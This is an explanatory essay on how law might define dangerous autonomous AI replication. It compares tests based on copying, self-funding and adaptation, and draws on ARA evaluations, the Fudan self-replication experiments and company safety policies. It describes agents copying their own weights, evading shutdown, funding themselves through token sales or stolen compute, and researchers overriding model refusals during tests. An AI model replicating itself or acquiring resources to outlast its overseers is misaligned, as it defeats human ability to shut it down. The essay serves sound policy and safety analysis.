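# Self-funding and adaptation as the legal test for dangerous AI replication

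## What autonomous replication and adaptation means

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, run copies of itself and adjust to obstacles without human help. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running code, browsing the web or paying for things. Today people and companies run agents, pay for them and can usually switch them off. An agent capable of ARA could in principle keep running after its makers and users had stopped supporting it. Since 2023, safety researchers have tried to measure how close AI systems come to that. A law in this area would have to name the act or condition it forbids, and ARA combines several.

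### What it takes to run a model

Training a large language model produces a file of numbers called the model weights. To get output from the model, someone has to load this file into the memory of graphics processors, the chips that do the arithmetic, and run a program that feeds text in and passes text out. Engineers call this inference, and it costs money for as long as it continues, because someone has to own or rent the processors and pay for the electricity. An agent also needs a harness, or scaffolding, which is ordinary software that gives the model its goal, carries out the commands the model writes, and adds the results to the model's next input.

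The equipment is not especially exotic. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used several versions of Qwen, an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights. The largest version they used has 122 billion weights, which take up about 122 gigabytes at one byte each. They ran it on two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and ran a version with 27 billion weights on one.

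A model's weights do not change in use, so many copies of the same model normally run at once. A company with a popular chatbot loads the same weights onto many machines, and each machine serves many users at the same time in separate sessions. Agents add more sessions, since many are designed to let the model hand part of a job to a new session of itself. So "a copy" can mean another machine with the weights loaded, or only another session on a machine already running them. The number of copies depends on which meaning is used, but with either meaning, a high number is normal for a commercial service.

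It matters more who holds the weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, and an agent built on one of these models sends its requests to machines the company controls. Such an agent could copy its harness to a new server, but the model would stay behind, and the company could close the account. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, the models could not transfer their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen's instead. Once a person or an agent has installed a copy of an open-weight model, the copy no longer depends on its developer, but it still depends on a machine and on whoever pays for it.

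### The 2023 study

The usual definition of ARA comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Most of them worked at METR, an organisation (formerly ARC Evals) that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On their definition an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
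- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and take up another.

Two features of this wording matter later for the law. The phrase "to the extent that" makes ARA a matter of degree, with no set threshold. A system can also meet the definition without being able to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control. Kinniment and colleagues left out escape on purpose because they wanted a measure that would still bound the risk after the weights were leaked or stolen, when the agent would not need to escape.

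They were concerned because ARA makes other dangers hard to bound. A developer who tests a model before release can partly predict what it will do when people use it for a few hours. If the model can sustain itself, the developer has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years, with money to buy more computing power, train further, or pay people to commit crimes. Even crude harms such as blackmail could become serious at that scale.

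To see how near this was, the researchers built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same twelve tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to setting up a language model on a rented server and tricking a student volunteer into giving up university login details. Human overseers read the actions that could affect the outside world, intercepted the emails and played the student's part. They also overrode refusals by rewriting the model's "I cannot complete this task" into a statement that it would make a plan. The researchers were testing what the agents could do, not what they were inclined to do.

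Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on the four easiest of the 12 tasks: the password search, a phone call through an account the agent already had, a list of news headlines, and a figure to look up on Wikipedia. Many of the failures were failures to adapt. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing login page, gave up on one web host after a security check, and then got stuck in a loop on the next host's site. Another agent, told to make sure that its own program would restart after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the program down if it had been running on that machine.

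Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they thought were easier than ARA itself, so a system that failed most of them almost certainly lacked ARA, but passing them all would not show that a system had it. On that basis they judged the four agents "far from capable of ARA". They thought that better scaffolding, further training or a larger model might each change the result, and that their tests did not give good assurance about models built with, for example, a hundred times the effective computing power. They also pointed out that the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, although the extra training in between had aimed to make it helpful and harmless. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier version also worked with a shorter stretch of text at a time, but it does count against the idea that only deliberate training would produce these abilities.

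All this describes models from early 2023, and the finding is now dated. Researchers have since split ARA into smaller skills and tested them separately, most thoroughly in RepliBench, a 2025 test suite. In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that agents had installed working copies of a model on other machines in a test network, but those machines were deliberately vulnerable and the agents did not have to earn money.

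### How company policies have treated replication

ARA briefly had a formal role in how AI companies governed themselves. Anthropic's first voluntary safety policy, published in September 2023, called for "ASL-3", a package of stricter security and release controls, if a model showed signs of autonomous replication. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but the stricter package would no longer follow automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had used ARA because it wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and it had since concluded that replication abilities at the level first considered did not need ASL-3.

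Anthropic then completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since 8 July 2026 has no replication threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems in high-stakes settings that might carry out sabotage, and the automation of research. The sabotage threshold comes closest to ARA, but Anthropic expects it to apply in the near term mostly to AI systems working inside AI companies, which are a different case from an agent that funds itself on the internet.

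OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divided an earlier category, Model Autonomy, into three and kept only one of them, AI self-improvement, among the categories that can hold up a release. ARA became a "research category", which OpenAI studies but does not yet measure against a threshold. To enter the stricter group, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not discuss each criterion for ARA. It wrote that the threat models, the step-by-step accounts of how harm would come about, were not yet mature enough, and that ARA might qualify in future.

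OpenAI also defines ARA more narrowly than Kinniment and colleagues did. Its definition covers an ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It excludes abilities that rely on skills the company tracks in other categories. An agent that got its machines through advanced hacking would therefore fall under cybersecurity, and one that covered its own costs and harmed nobody would fall under no category.

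OpenAI was still using this arrangement on 1 September 2026, when it rated a new model under the framework in *Path to Astra*. The arrangement may change, because two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had announced that it would revise the framework after a security incident involving its own systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for regulators and published in May 2026, comes closer to legal language. It defines "loss of control" to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This criterion is based on criminal law and does not refer to replication.

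These changes do not mean that the companies found ARA safe. Anthropic made its change because the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify the controls attached to it. OpenAI made its change because nobody could yet describe and measure the danger well enough. Both companies were also assessing capability, meaning what a model could do if someone pushed it, because they have to decide before release. Air and colleagues distinguish this from propensity, which is whether a system tries to replicate. A law can address either, as well as conduct, meaning what an agent actually did and who let it.

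### Copying, resources and adaptation

For legal purposes, the four-part definition reduces to three elements. Copying means installing and starting another instance. Acquiring resources combines the first two parts of the definition, getting money and using it to get computing power. Adapting means finding another way when something fails, including when a provider, the police or a court takes away a machine or an account.

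Replication, self-funding and adaptation can occur separately. Suppose an insurance company runs a thousand copies of an agent to answer its customers' letters. The company is the sponsor, so it pays the bills and can stop paying. Now suppose a single agent, with no copies, rents a server, sells small programming jobs and pays the rent from what it earns. It has no sponsor who could stop it by withdrawing funding. If the hosting firm shuts down the server, the agent stops unless it can find another. If it can, someone has to find it again each time it moves. Copying makes this worse because, as Air and colleagues put it, an agent that spreads by itself cannot be contained at a single point and every copy must be disabled. The insurer's thousand copies don't add to the difficulty, because closing one account stops them all.

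### What a legal test has to do

A legal test is a rule for deciding whether a law covers a case. A good test covers the dangerous cases, excludes the harmless ones, and has conditions that a court or regulator can check. A law that prohibited more than a hundred copies of any agent would be easy enough to check against server records, but in the example above it would cover the harmless insurer and miss the dangerous lone agent.

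AI companies have met the same difficulties with their own thresholds. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance because predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real concern required. It now asks its staff for a reasoned case that a model is far enough from a threshold. A company can do this because it can revise its policy several times a year and trust its own experts' judgment. A criminal statute is less flexible, since people are entitled to know beforehand what it forbids and a prosecutor has to prove each element from evidence such as invoices, logs and contracts. Yet the facts that are easiest to prove, such as the number of copies, may be poor evidence of danger. The ability to recover from a shutdown is much better evidence, but it may not be observable until someone attempts a shutdown.

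There are four main positions on where to draw the legal line. A copying test would prohibit an AI system from creating running copies of itself without human approval, whoever pays for them. A self-funding test would apply once an agent covers its own running costs from resources it obtains itself, which requires defining when income covers costs (the break-even condition). An adaptation test would apply once an agent can restore its operation after losing machines, accounts or income. Others think no new line is needed, because existing criminal law on fraud, theft and computer intrusion already covers the harmful things such an agent would do by holding the people responsible for it liable.

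## The case for prohibiting unapproved copying

International statements on AI risk have mostly treated replication as a matter of permission. On this view, people may run as many copies of an AI system as they like, but the system may not copy itself unless a person agrees. The copying test would make this rule law.

### What scientists and governments have agreed

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of "red lines" for AI systems. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial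 Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater abilities.

"Should be able to" may refer to what a system can do or to what people let it do. FAR.AI, a research organisation, read the phrase in the first, stronger sense in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, its account of the meeting, and wrote that the scientists wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can replicate autonomously. A law that did this would apply to developers before release, and the scientists did want developers to show in advance, by testing or even mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross a line. The copying test is more modest because it applies only when a system makes a copy. The phrase "approval and assistance" is also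 stricter than it looks, because an agent that copies itself on its owner's orders but does all the work alone has approval and no assistance.

Two months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China is not among the signatories. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from AI systems able or inclined to evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". They also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, which the UK government described as a first, but they did not prohibit anything.

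Recital 110, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, lists risks from general-purpose AI models, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" (European Commission, *Recital 110*). Recitals explain the reasons for a law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties of their own. The code of practice for providers of such models goes a little further. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires them always to assess four risks, including loss of control, and the code counts self-replication among the possible sources of that risk. None of these texts makes it an offence for an AI system to copy itself, or for a person to let it.

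### The Fudan experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether existing AI systems could carry out the whole process of copying themselves. OpenAI and Google had tested their models on separate parts of the process and reported that the models failed most of them. The Fudan researchers counted a replication as successful only if the copy was running, had the same functions as the original and would keep running if the original stopped.

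The researchers used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, each in a harness that let it type commands on a computer. They told each system to start a running copy of itself on the same computer and then did not intervene. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine. Neither model refused in any trial. Some failures came from simple misunderstandings. In three trials the Llama system never worked out how to replicate, and at times it started a dummy server instead of a working model. In another failed trial, a system shut down the program running its own model because it suspected a conflict between two programs. When told to have their copies make further copies, both models managed it at least once.

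In March 2025 the same group published a larger study. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models with between about 2 billion and 123 billion weights, ten times each. This time the system had to copy itself into a separate software environment on the same physical server. It had to:

- log in to a service that imitated a cloud provider's sign-in and opened the new environment;
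- transfer its weights and harness;
- install the supporting software, some of which the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements;
- start the model and then the harness.

Larger models had two hours for this, and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A tester then sent the new copy a greeting, and the trial counted as a success if the copy responded.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, although the paper's discussion section still gives the number as nine. The best two succeeded in seven trials out of ten. A Qwen model with about 14 billion weights, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark also tended to replicate more often (the correlation was 0.69), so newer models should be better at it, and they seem to be. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic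 test from October 2026 in which an openly available model spread to every machine in an eight-machine network in four of five trials. Anthropic had made the machines trivial to break into, so the test is weak evidence of hacking ability, but it leaves little doubt that the model can copy itself.

The Fudan researchers gave their systems nearly everything else that copying requires. The weights were already in the system's working folder, and the researchers provided the processors for the second copy. In the 2025 study, they also put the login details in the instruction itself. They called that step "resource acquisition", but the system only had to present credentials it already had, and it did not have to pay for the machine. Pan and colleagues said openly that they were measuring only replication, which they treated as "orthogonal" to acquiring resources. Their definition assumes a target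 device to which the system already has access.

### What a ban on copying would offer

The best argument for the copying test is that copying is a definite event. The weights, usually a file of many gigabytes, must reach a machine, where a program loads them into memory and starts answering requests. Hosting firms keep records of the machines they open, and the machines themselves can log transfers and new programs. A court could ask, much as the Fudan tester did, whether a second system was running and responded when someone wrote to it. In a 2024 passage that Pan and colleagues quote, Russell likewise called self-replication "relatively easy to define and check for algorithmically, at least for simple attempts".

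A self-funding test would be harder to apply, because a prosecutor would have to compare an agent's income with its costs over some period.

Copying also tends to happen early in the scenarios people fear. METR, which Pan and colleagues also quote, argued that the harm from a misaligned agent (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) is limited as long as people can easily catch it and shut it down, and that replication raises the limit by giving the agent ways to avoid shutdown. A law that applies from the first unapproved copy leaves the authorities two machines to find, while one that applies only once the agent supports itself may leave them hundreds. Russell would also forbid failed attempts, because he thinks they show unacceptable intent. Laws that require a licence for explosives similarly apply to people who have not hurt anyone yet.

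A copying rule would also cover agents that neither earn nor spend money. Pan and colleagues defended giving their systems a second machine on the grounds that people already let agents manage servers, and that an agent may find the password for another computer while reading files. An agent that used such a password to copy itself onto a neglected office server would earn nothing and pay nothing, and the firm would pay for the electricity without knowing why. A copying test would apply at once, while a self-funding test might not apply for a long time, if ever.

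### What counts as approval

The difficulty is that commercial services also routinely start and stop copies without seeking approval. A company that runs a chatbot usually sets a minimum and maximum number of copies and a rule for adjusting the number between them, such as adding a machine whenever the existing ones are more than 70 per cent busy. Ordinary software then rents a machine when demand rises, loads the weights onto it and sends it some of the traffic, and shuts it down when demand falls. Engineers call this automatic scaling.

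Suppose a service runs 20 copies at night and 400 at midday, so it starts 380 copies every day. If the law required a person to approve each one, and each approval took a minute, one employee would spend more than six hours a day on approvals and would presumably soon stop checking them. The company would therefore have to give a standing approval when it sets the maximum number of copies.

In the simplest arrangement, the scaling software makes the copies and the model has no part in it, so a defender of the test can reply that automatic scaling is not self-replication. But this would be a weak distinction for a statute to rely on, because companies now let agents write and run the code that manages their servers. If an engineer asks an agent to keep a service fast, and the agent raises the maximum number of copies from 400 to 600, an AI system has caused 200 more copies of a model to run,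 perhaps the same model that it runs on itself. The engineer approved the goal but never considered the number, so whether this is "explicit human approval" depends on how a court reads the instruction.

Neither the scientists in Beijing nor the ministers in Seoul said whose approval counts. The World Economic Forum (2025) raised the same question when it gave "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line. A criminal who tells an agent to spread to as many machines as possible has given it explicit human approval. So did the Fudan researchers when they told their systems to replicate. Their trials crossed the Beijing red line only if it requires human assistance as well as approval. If approval alone is enough, the systems did not break the rule, though the trials show that they could. A workable law would have to require approval from someone in particular, such as the owner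 of the machine or the person who pays for it.

The word "itself" is also a problem. When Air and colleagues had Claude and GPT models install Qwen's weights on other machines, the new systems were not copies of the agents that installed them. The Beijing wording also covers new systems "of similar or greater abilities", but it would not cover a strong model that set up dozens of weaker ones.

The Fudan results also count against the stronger reading of the red line, under which nobody should develop a system that *can* replicate. By early 2025 anyone could download a model with that ability and run it on a good home computer. Banning the ability would have made a large share of the better open-weight models illegal, though they probably weren't spreading because they had no machines or money of their own. The second machine was free in the experiments, but outside the laboratory someone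 has to pay for it. An unapproved copy is a much smaller problem if the machine's owner will notice it and switch it off within a week than if it can keep running.

### Registering every copy

One way to keep the copying test is to define approval as an entry in a register. Blycha and colleagues propose this in detail in their Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The person or company responsible for an AI agent would register it, as owners register cars and ships. The entry would link the agent to that person or company and to a machine-readable mandate setting out what the agent may do.

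The mandate would include a replication policy, in which the responsible person decides in advance whether the agent may make copies, for what purpose, how many, on which models and hosts, how much each copy may spend, and whether copies may make copies of their own. Blycha and colleagues want this settled beforehand because agents replicate too fast for anyone to decide each case. When an agent starts to make a copy, control software attached to the agent would check the request against the policy. If the request is within the limits, the copy would get its own entry under its creator's, with permissions no wider than its creator's, and withdrawing the creator's authority would also withdraw the copy's. The contracts behind the mandate could make the responsible person liable for any copy made outside the policy.

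A ban on unapproved copying would distinguish an insurance company that runs a thousand agents to answer letters from an agent that copies itself onto the office server. The company would write the thousand into its copying policy, and nobody would have to approve the copies one by one. The agent's copy would have no entry on the register. A court would need to decide only whether the copies were on the register and within the policy, not whether their number was dangerous.

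The scheme cannot stop anyone, or any agent, from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside the scheme, a large gap that Blycha and colleagues acknowledge. The unregistered copy would only find it harder to get money and machines, because participating banks, hosting firms and shops would refuse to deal with an agent that cannot show a valid registration. This protection grows with the share of businesses that check. At the start few would check, and companies that registered their agents would bear the expense while unregistered agents could still deal with plenty of businesses. Blycha and colleagues take this as a reason to require registration early, since agents deployed before then have no record of who created them.

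The scheme could be expensive. The EU already makes providers register high-risk AI systems in a database, but a provider registers a system once, before putting it on the market. The Beijing scientists asked governments to register models and training runs above a certain size, of which there are not very many. A register of running copies would be much larger. If each start in the service described above counted as a new agent, that one service would open 380 entries a day and close as many, or about 277,000 changes a year. Every business that deals with agents would also need software to check credentials. The government or an independent body it accredits would have to run the register, and Blycha and colleagues want the operator to be independent of every AI company and to owe legal duties to a court or regulator. For now, the scheme would also depend on Nooriam, the company that developed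 and still maintains its open protocols. How well the scheme would work is unknown, and a planned simulation to compare different versions of it has not yet been done.

A cheaper register could list each sponsor once, with a limit on its number of copies. The insurer would be as safe as under the full scheme, but a bank could not tell from the register whether a particular agent was one of the insurer's thousand copies or an unapproved copy using the insurer's name.

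Under either version of the copying test, a student who starts a second instance of an open-weight agent on a home computer and forgets to register it would break the rule without endangering anyone, while the lone agent that pays for its own hosting would comply. Blycha and colleagues' proposal would still cover the lone agent, but only because it would require an entry for every agent that does anything of consequence, whether or not it replicates. That requirement would ensure that some person answers for the agent even if the law did not mention copying.

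## The case for a self-funding test

Supporters of a self-funding test think the law should begin with the lone agent that pays its own hosting bill, because nobody can stop it by refusing to pay.

### Why it matters who pays

A sponsor can stop its agents by not paying for them, without knowing how they work or where the machines are. A court can also identify the sponsor from the bill. If the sponsor goes bankrupt, or the employee who set up the agents leaves and everyone forgets about them, the hosting firm eventually closes the account for non-payment and the agents stop without anyone deciding to stop them.

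That protection disappears if the agent pays. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across several organisations, describes a population of copies that outlives its task. An organisation thinks it has decommissioned the copies, but they keep using resources and taking actions that others can trace back to it, without oversight.

Google DeepMind adopted a version of this idea in May 2024, when it published its first *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model would reach the framework's "autonomy" threshold if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The company reasoned that a lack of resources would not limit how far such a model could expand its activity. Because the threshold required copies as well as resources, a lone agent that could fund itself but not run copies would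 not have reached it.

### From sponsored to self-sovereign agents

The most detailed account of how an agent might come to pay its own way is by Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts online without needing people to take part. It has four properties:

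- Operational independence: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without a person overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it gets, manages and spends enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep going "without a fixed human sponsor".
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so that no single person or company can easily shut it down.
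- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep working when conditions change.

The list is close to the 2023 definition of ARA but adds the sponsor. Qu and colleagues also limit their analysis to agents that pursue a goal set by the developer, such as making money or surviving for a long time, without changing it. An agent can therefore be self-sovereign while doing what its developer told it to do.

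Qu and colleagues arrange the properties into four levels. At Level 1, a sponsor provides the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can shut the agent down by stopping the program or cancelling its passwords. At Level 2, the agent holds and spends its own money, and expects to earn at least what it costs to run. At Level 3, it can also start new instances, pass its keys and memory to them, and continue through them if the original disappears. At Level 4, it also revises its strategies and code, tests changes before using them, and reverses those that make things worse.

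A self-funding test would apply at Level 2, where the agent still runs on one company's machines or through one account, and the company can shut it down however much money the agent has. Qu and colleagues call this the "choke point" of Level 2. Supporters of the test see this as an advantage, because the law would apply while a single shutdown could still stop the agent.

This depends on agents reaching the levels in order, but they don't have to. The systems in the Fudan experiments copied themselves without earning anything, and an agent on stolen machines could reach Level 3 without passing through Level 2.

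### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues express the Level 2 threshold as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over some period, such as a day or a week. Revenue is uncertain, so the condition uses the expected revenue E[R], the average of the possible amounts weighted by their probabilities. The terms on the right are the running costs over the same period. The amounts below are invented.

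| Term | What it covers | Dollars a day |
|---|---|---|
| C_inf | running the model (inference) | 18 |
| C_tool | outside tools and paid software services | 4 |
| C_cloud | rented servers and storage | 3 |
| C_tx | fees for cryptocurrency payments | 1 |
| C_retry | work wasted on failures and repeated attempts | 4 |
| Total | | 30 |

The categories overlap a little. Failed attempts also use the model, so their cost will appear on the inference bill, and an accountant could not easily separate the $4 from the $18. This matters little for a legal test because only the total counts, as long as nobody counts the same item twice.

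Suppose the agent expects to earn 36 dollars a day, leaving a surplus of 6 dollars a day, or 180 dollars after 30 days. If setting up a copy costs 180 dollars, including a few days' running costs until the copy finds work, the agent can afford one every 30 days. If every copy earned as much as the original and saved up for copies of its own, there would be eight agents after 90 days and 4,096 after 360.

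This would probably not happen even if nobody took any of the copies down, because they would be competing for the same customers. If each one's revenue fell by a sixth, to 30 dollars, there would be no surplus and growth would stop. Higher costs would also slow growth. If the agent failed twice as often and wasted 8 dollars a day instead of 4, it would need 90 days to pay for a copy. So an agent that meets the condition can keep itself going, but one that only just meets it is a long way from rapid growth.

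An agent whose expected revenue exceeds its costs can still run out of money. If it earns its 36 dollars a day as a single payment of 1,080 dollars at the end of each 30 days, it needs 900 dollars in hand to get through the first month. An agent with large savings, on the other hand, can run for months while earning less than it spends. A law based on the inequality alone would miss this agent, although its sponsor has as little power over it as over an agent that covers its own costs.

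### What a cryptocurrency wallet changes

An agent that earns money needs somewhere to keep it. Banks require customers to prove their identity, so Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to use cryptocurrency wallets, where whoever holds the secret key controls the money. Some companies that sell such wallets for agents claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn, spend and survive on its own.

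*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists this claim among the field's common misconceptions. The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with members at several universities, published the survey in June 2026 and revised it in August. The survey distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", which is acting on one's own perception and learning, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, and the operator can still switch off the servers. A wallet lets the agent pay without asking a person each time, which Allen and colleagues call automation, and ordinary payment systems can do that too.

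But the same survey warns of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", which it defines as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down and may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might release one deliberately, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its closed environment and copy itself. The definition does not mention income. The two passages suggest that money is one of several things an agent needs to become unstoppable, and that a wallet is poor evidence that it has the others.

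A bank can freeze an account, but Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the payment system. Whether the developer can still intervene depends on how the wallets are arranged. With a shared wallet, all the copies pay into and draw from one fund, and the developer can stop them by emptying it. With independent wallets, each copy keeps what it earns and the developer has no control. In an intermediate, dual arrangement, each copy has a private wallet for its running costs and sends part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer.

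Qu and colleagues expect the shared and dual arrangements to appear first because the developer profits from both. The dual arrangement should worry legislators most, because the developer has a reason to release as many agents as possible and cannot stop them by withdrawing money. But the payments leave a trail to the developer.

### Drafting the test

A self-funding test must count only resources that the agent can use without a person's approval and that no person can withdraw. Without that limit, a definition such as "An agent is self-funding if, over any period of 90 days, it obtains resources worth at least its running costs" would cover many ordinary business tools. A company that pays 30 dollars a day for a sales agent does so because the agent brings in more than that, but the money goes to the company's account, and the company can switch off the agent whenever it likes.

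Choosing the period over which to average revenue is harder. Suppose an agent's only revenue is 5,000 dollars from a stranger who finds it amusing. Averaged over 90 days, that is about 56 dollars a day, which exceeds its running costs of 30 dollars a day, so the agent meets the test. But its expected revenue for the next 90 days is zero. The inequality concerns expected revenue, while a court has records of past revenue.

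A longer period would make a single payment count for less. Over a year, 5,000 dollars is less than 14 dollars a day, which would not meet the test. But an agent with a steady income would then have to run for most of a year before anyone could show that it met the test. With a period of a week, an agent would qualify after one job worth 210 dollars. Qu and colleagues add that an agent can sustain itself on income from a narrow field or from occasional good periods, so it does not need a steady income to survive.

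The test may be right to count an agent living on a 5,000 dollar gift as self-funding. At 30 dollars a day the money lasts 166 days, and during that time nobody can stop the agent by withholding payment. The same is true if an owner puts 5,000 dollars into an agent's wallet, throws away the key and leaves. The argument that someone who pays can stop paying holds only if the payments come in instalments. If the test excluded gifts, it would miss both an agent funded by a rich admirer and an agent whose owner paid in advance.

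A token sale is similar. The agent, or someone acting for it, creates a new cryptocurrency, and people buy it hoping its price will rise. According to Qu and colleagues, most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically "meme coins", tokens whose value comes from little except popularity. The buyers cannot ask for their money back, so the proceeds make the agent no more dependent on a sponsor than wages would, though they are likely to be a one-off.

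Free cloud credits are a problem for the inequality because they could let an agent satisfy it without earning anything. Cloud companies often give these credits to new customers. The credits reduce C_cloud, and generous enough credits could bring every cost down to zero. An agent with no revenue would then meet the condition, which requires only that revenue at least equal costs. Stolen computing power has the same effect, since the victim pays for the electricity.

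The law would need to value computing power at its rental price. If the agent in the example used a hijacked office server in place of the inference and cloud services, it would be obtaining 21 dollars' worth of resources a day and would need only 9 dollars a day in income to meet the test. Google DeepMind's old threshold mentioned only hardware the model rents, so it would not have covered theft.

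All these cases could follow the rule that a resource counts as the agent's own unless some person knowingly provides it and can withdraw it. The 5,000 dollars would count from the moment they arrived, as would token proceeds and stolen computing power. Free credits would mostly not count, because the company that gave them can cancel them, although it may not know that its customer is an agent.

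With that rule, the law could also measure how long an agent could keep running, rather than its income. The second draft would define an agent as self-funding if it could run for 90 days on its own resources. The agent with the 5,000 dollars would qualify for about 77 days, until its balance fell below 2,700 dollars. Judging an agent with a good income and few savings would still require a forecast, so this would reduce the difficulty but not remove it.

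The law would also have to define whose finances it measures. If an agent spends its entire surplus on new copies, or lends money to copies that are losing money, some of these agents will meet the test and others will not. Counting all agents that share a wallet as one agent is simple, but the law would then treat a group with separate wallets as many small agents, even if the group had just as much money in total.

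### Who can see the books

The drafting problems would be manageable if a regulator could see an agent's complete accounts, but normally nobody has them. The hosting firm knows what it charged for the server, the company that runs the model knows what it charged for inference, and customers know what they paid, but none of them can compare the agent's income with its costs. On a public blockchain, anyone can see the payments into and out of a wallet, but not who owns it or whether a payment was a sale, a gift or an owner moving money between two wallets.

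It may even be unclear whether there is an agent. Another IC3 study, reported by The Defiant in *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous On-Chain Trading*, looked at more than 1,900 AI-agent projects in cryptocurrency, whose tokens had a combined value of over $3 billion. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that agents were trading on their own. A regulator who looked for wallets with a large income and an AI label would find many of these projects, and would then have to work out which ones people were running by hand.

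Financial regulation gives limited help. Allen and colleagues explain that under 2013 guidance from the US financial crime agency FinCEN, people who exchange or administer virtual currency count as money transmitters, with the duties that follow, but ordinary users do not. The rules therefore apply mainly where people change cryptocurrency into ordinary money or back, and an agent that earned cryptocurrency and spent it directly on servers might never do either. Prosecutors have since tried to go further, for example by arguing that people who keep a payment service running are operating a regulated business, whoever wrote the software. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator would be if an agent funded and ran the service, and they think it unclear whom the law could reach if no human directed the agent's transactions.

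Some American legislators have proposed rules that do not require measuring an AI system's income. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in its 2025–2026 session, would prevent the law from recognising AI systems as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. All assets associated with an AI system would legally belong to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives has nearly the same wording. The bills mainly aim to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons, but a rule like this would apply to the lone agent from the first dollar it received.

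The rule determines who owns the money, but an agent with the key to a wallet can spend what is in it, whether or not Ohio law recognises that it controls anything. The bill also does not settle who the responsible person is when different people developed, deployed and operated the agent. With an open-weight model, the developer may never have heard of the deployer.

Alexander and Caviola (2026) reported in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* that four states had banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. They think such bans are premature. They accept that legal rights might help a rogue agent accumulate wealth, but suggest that a narrower ban, for example on AI access to bank accounts, would deal with that risk better. They also give the opposite argument, that an agent with goals of its own needs money or computing power to pursue them, so a court that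 could fine it or take its assets would have some influence over it, as courts have over companies.

Qu and colleagues propose a compromise in which a court could freeze or seize the agent's funds, and people who helped to deploy it or profited from it would remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards. This would prevent an owner from blaming the agent and keeping the money. It would work best for funds held by a company that obeys court orders and worst for a wallet that only the agent can open, which is the kind a self-sovereign agent would use.

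### Whether the line comes too late

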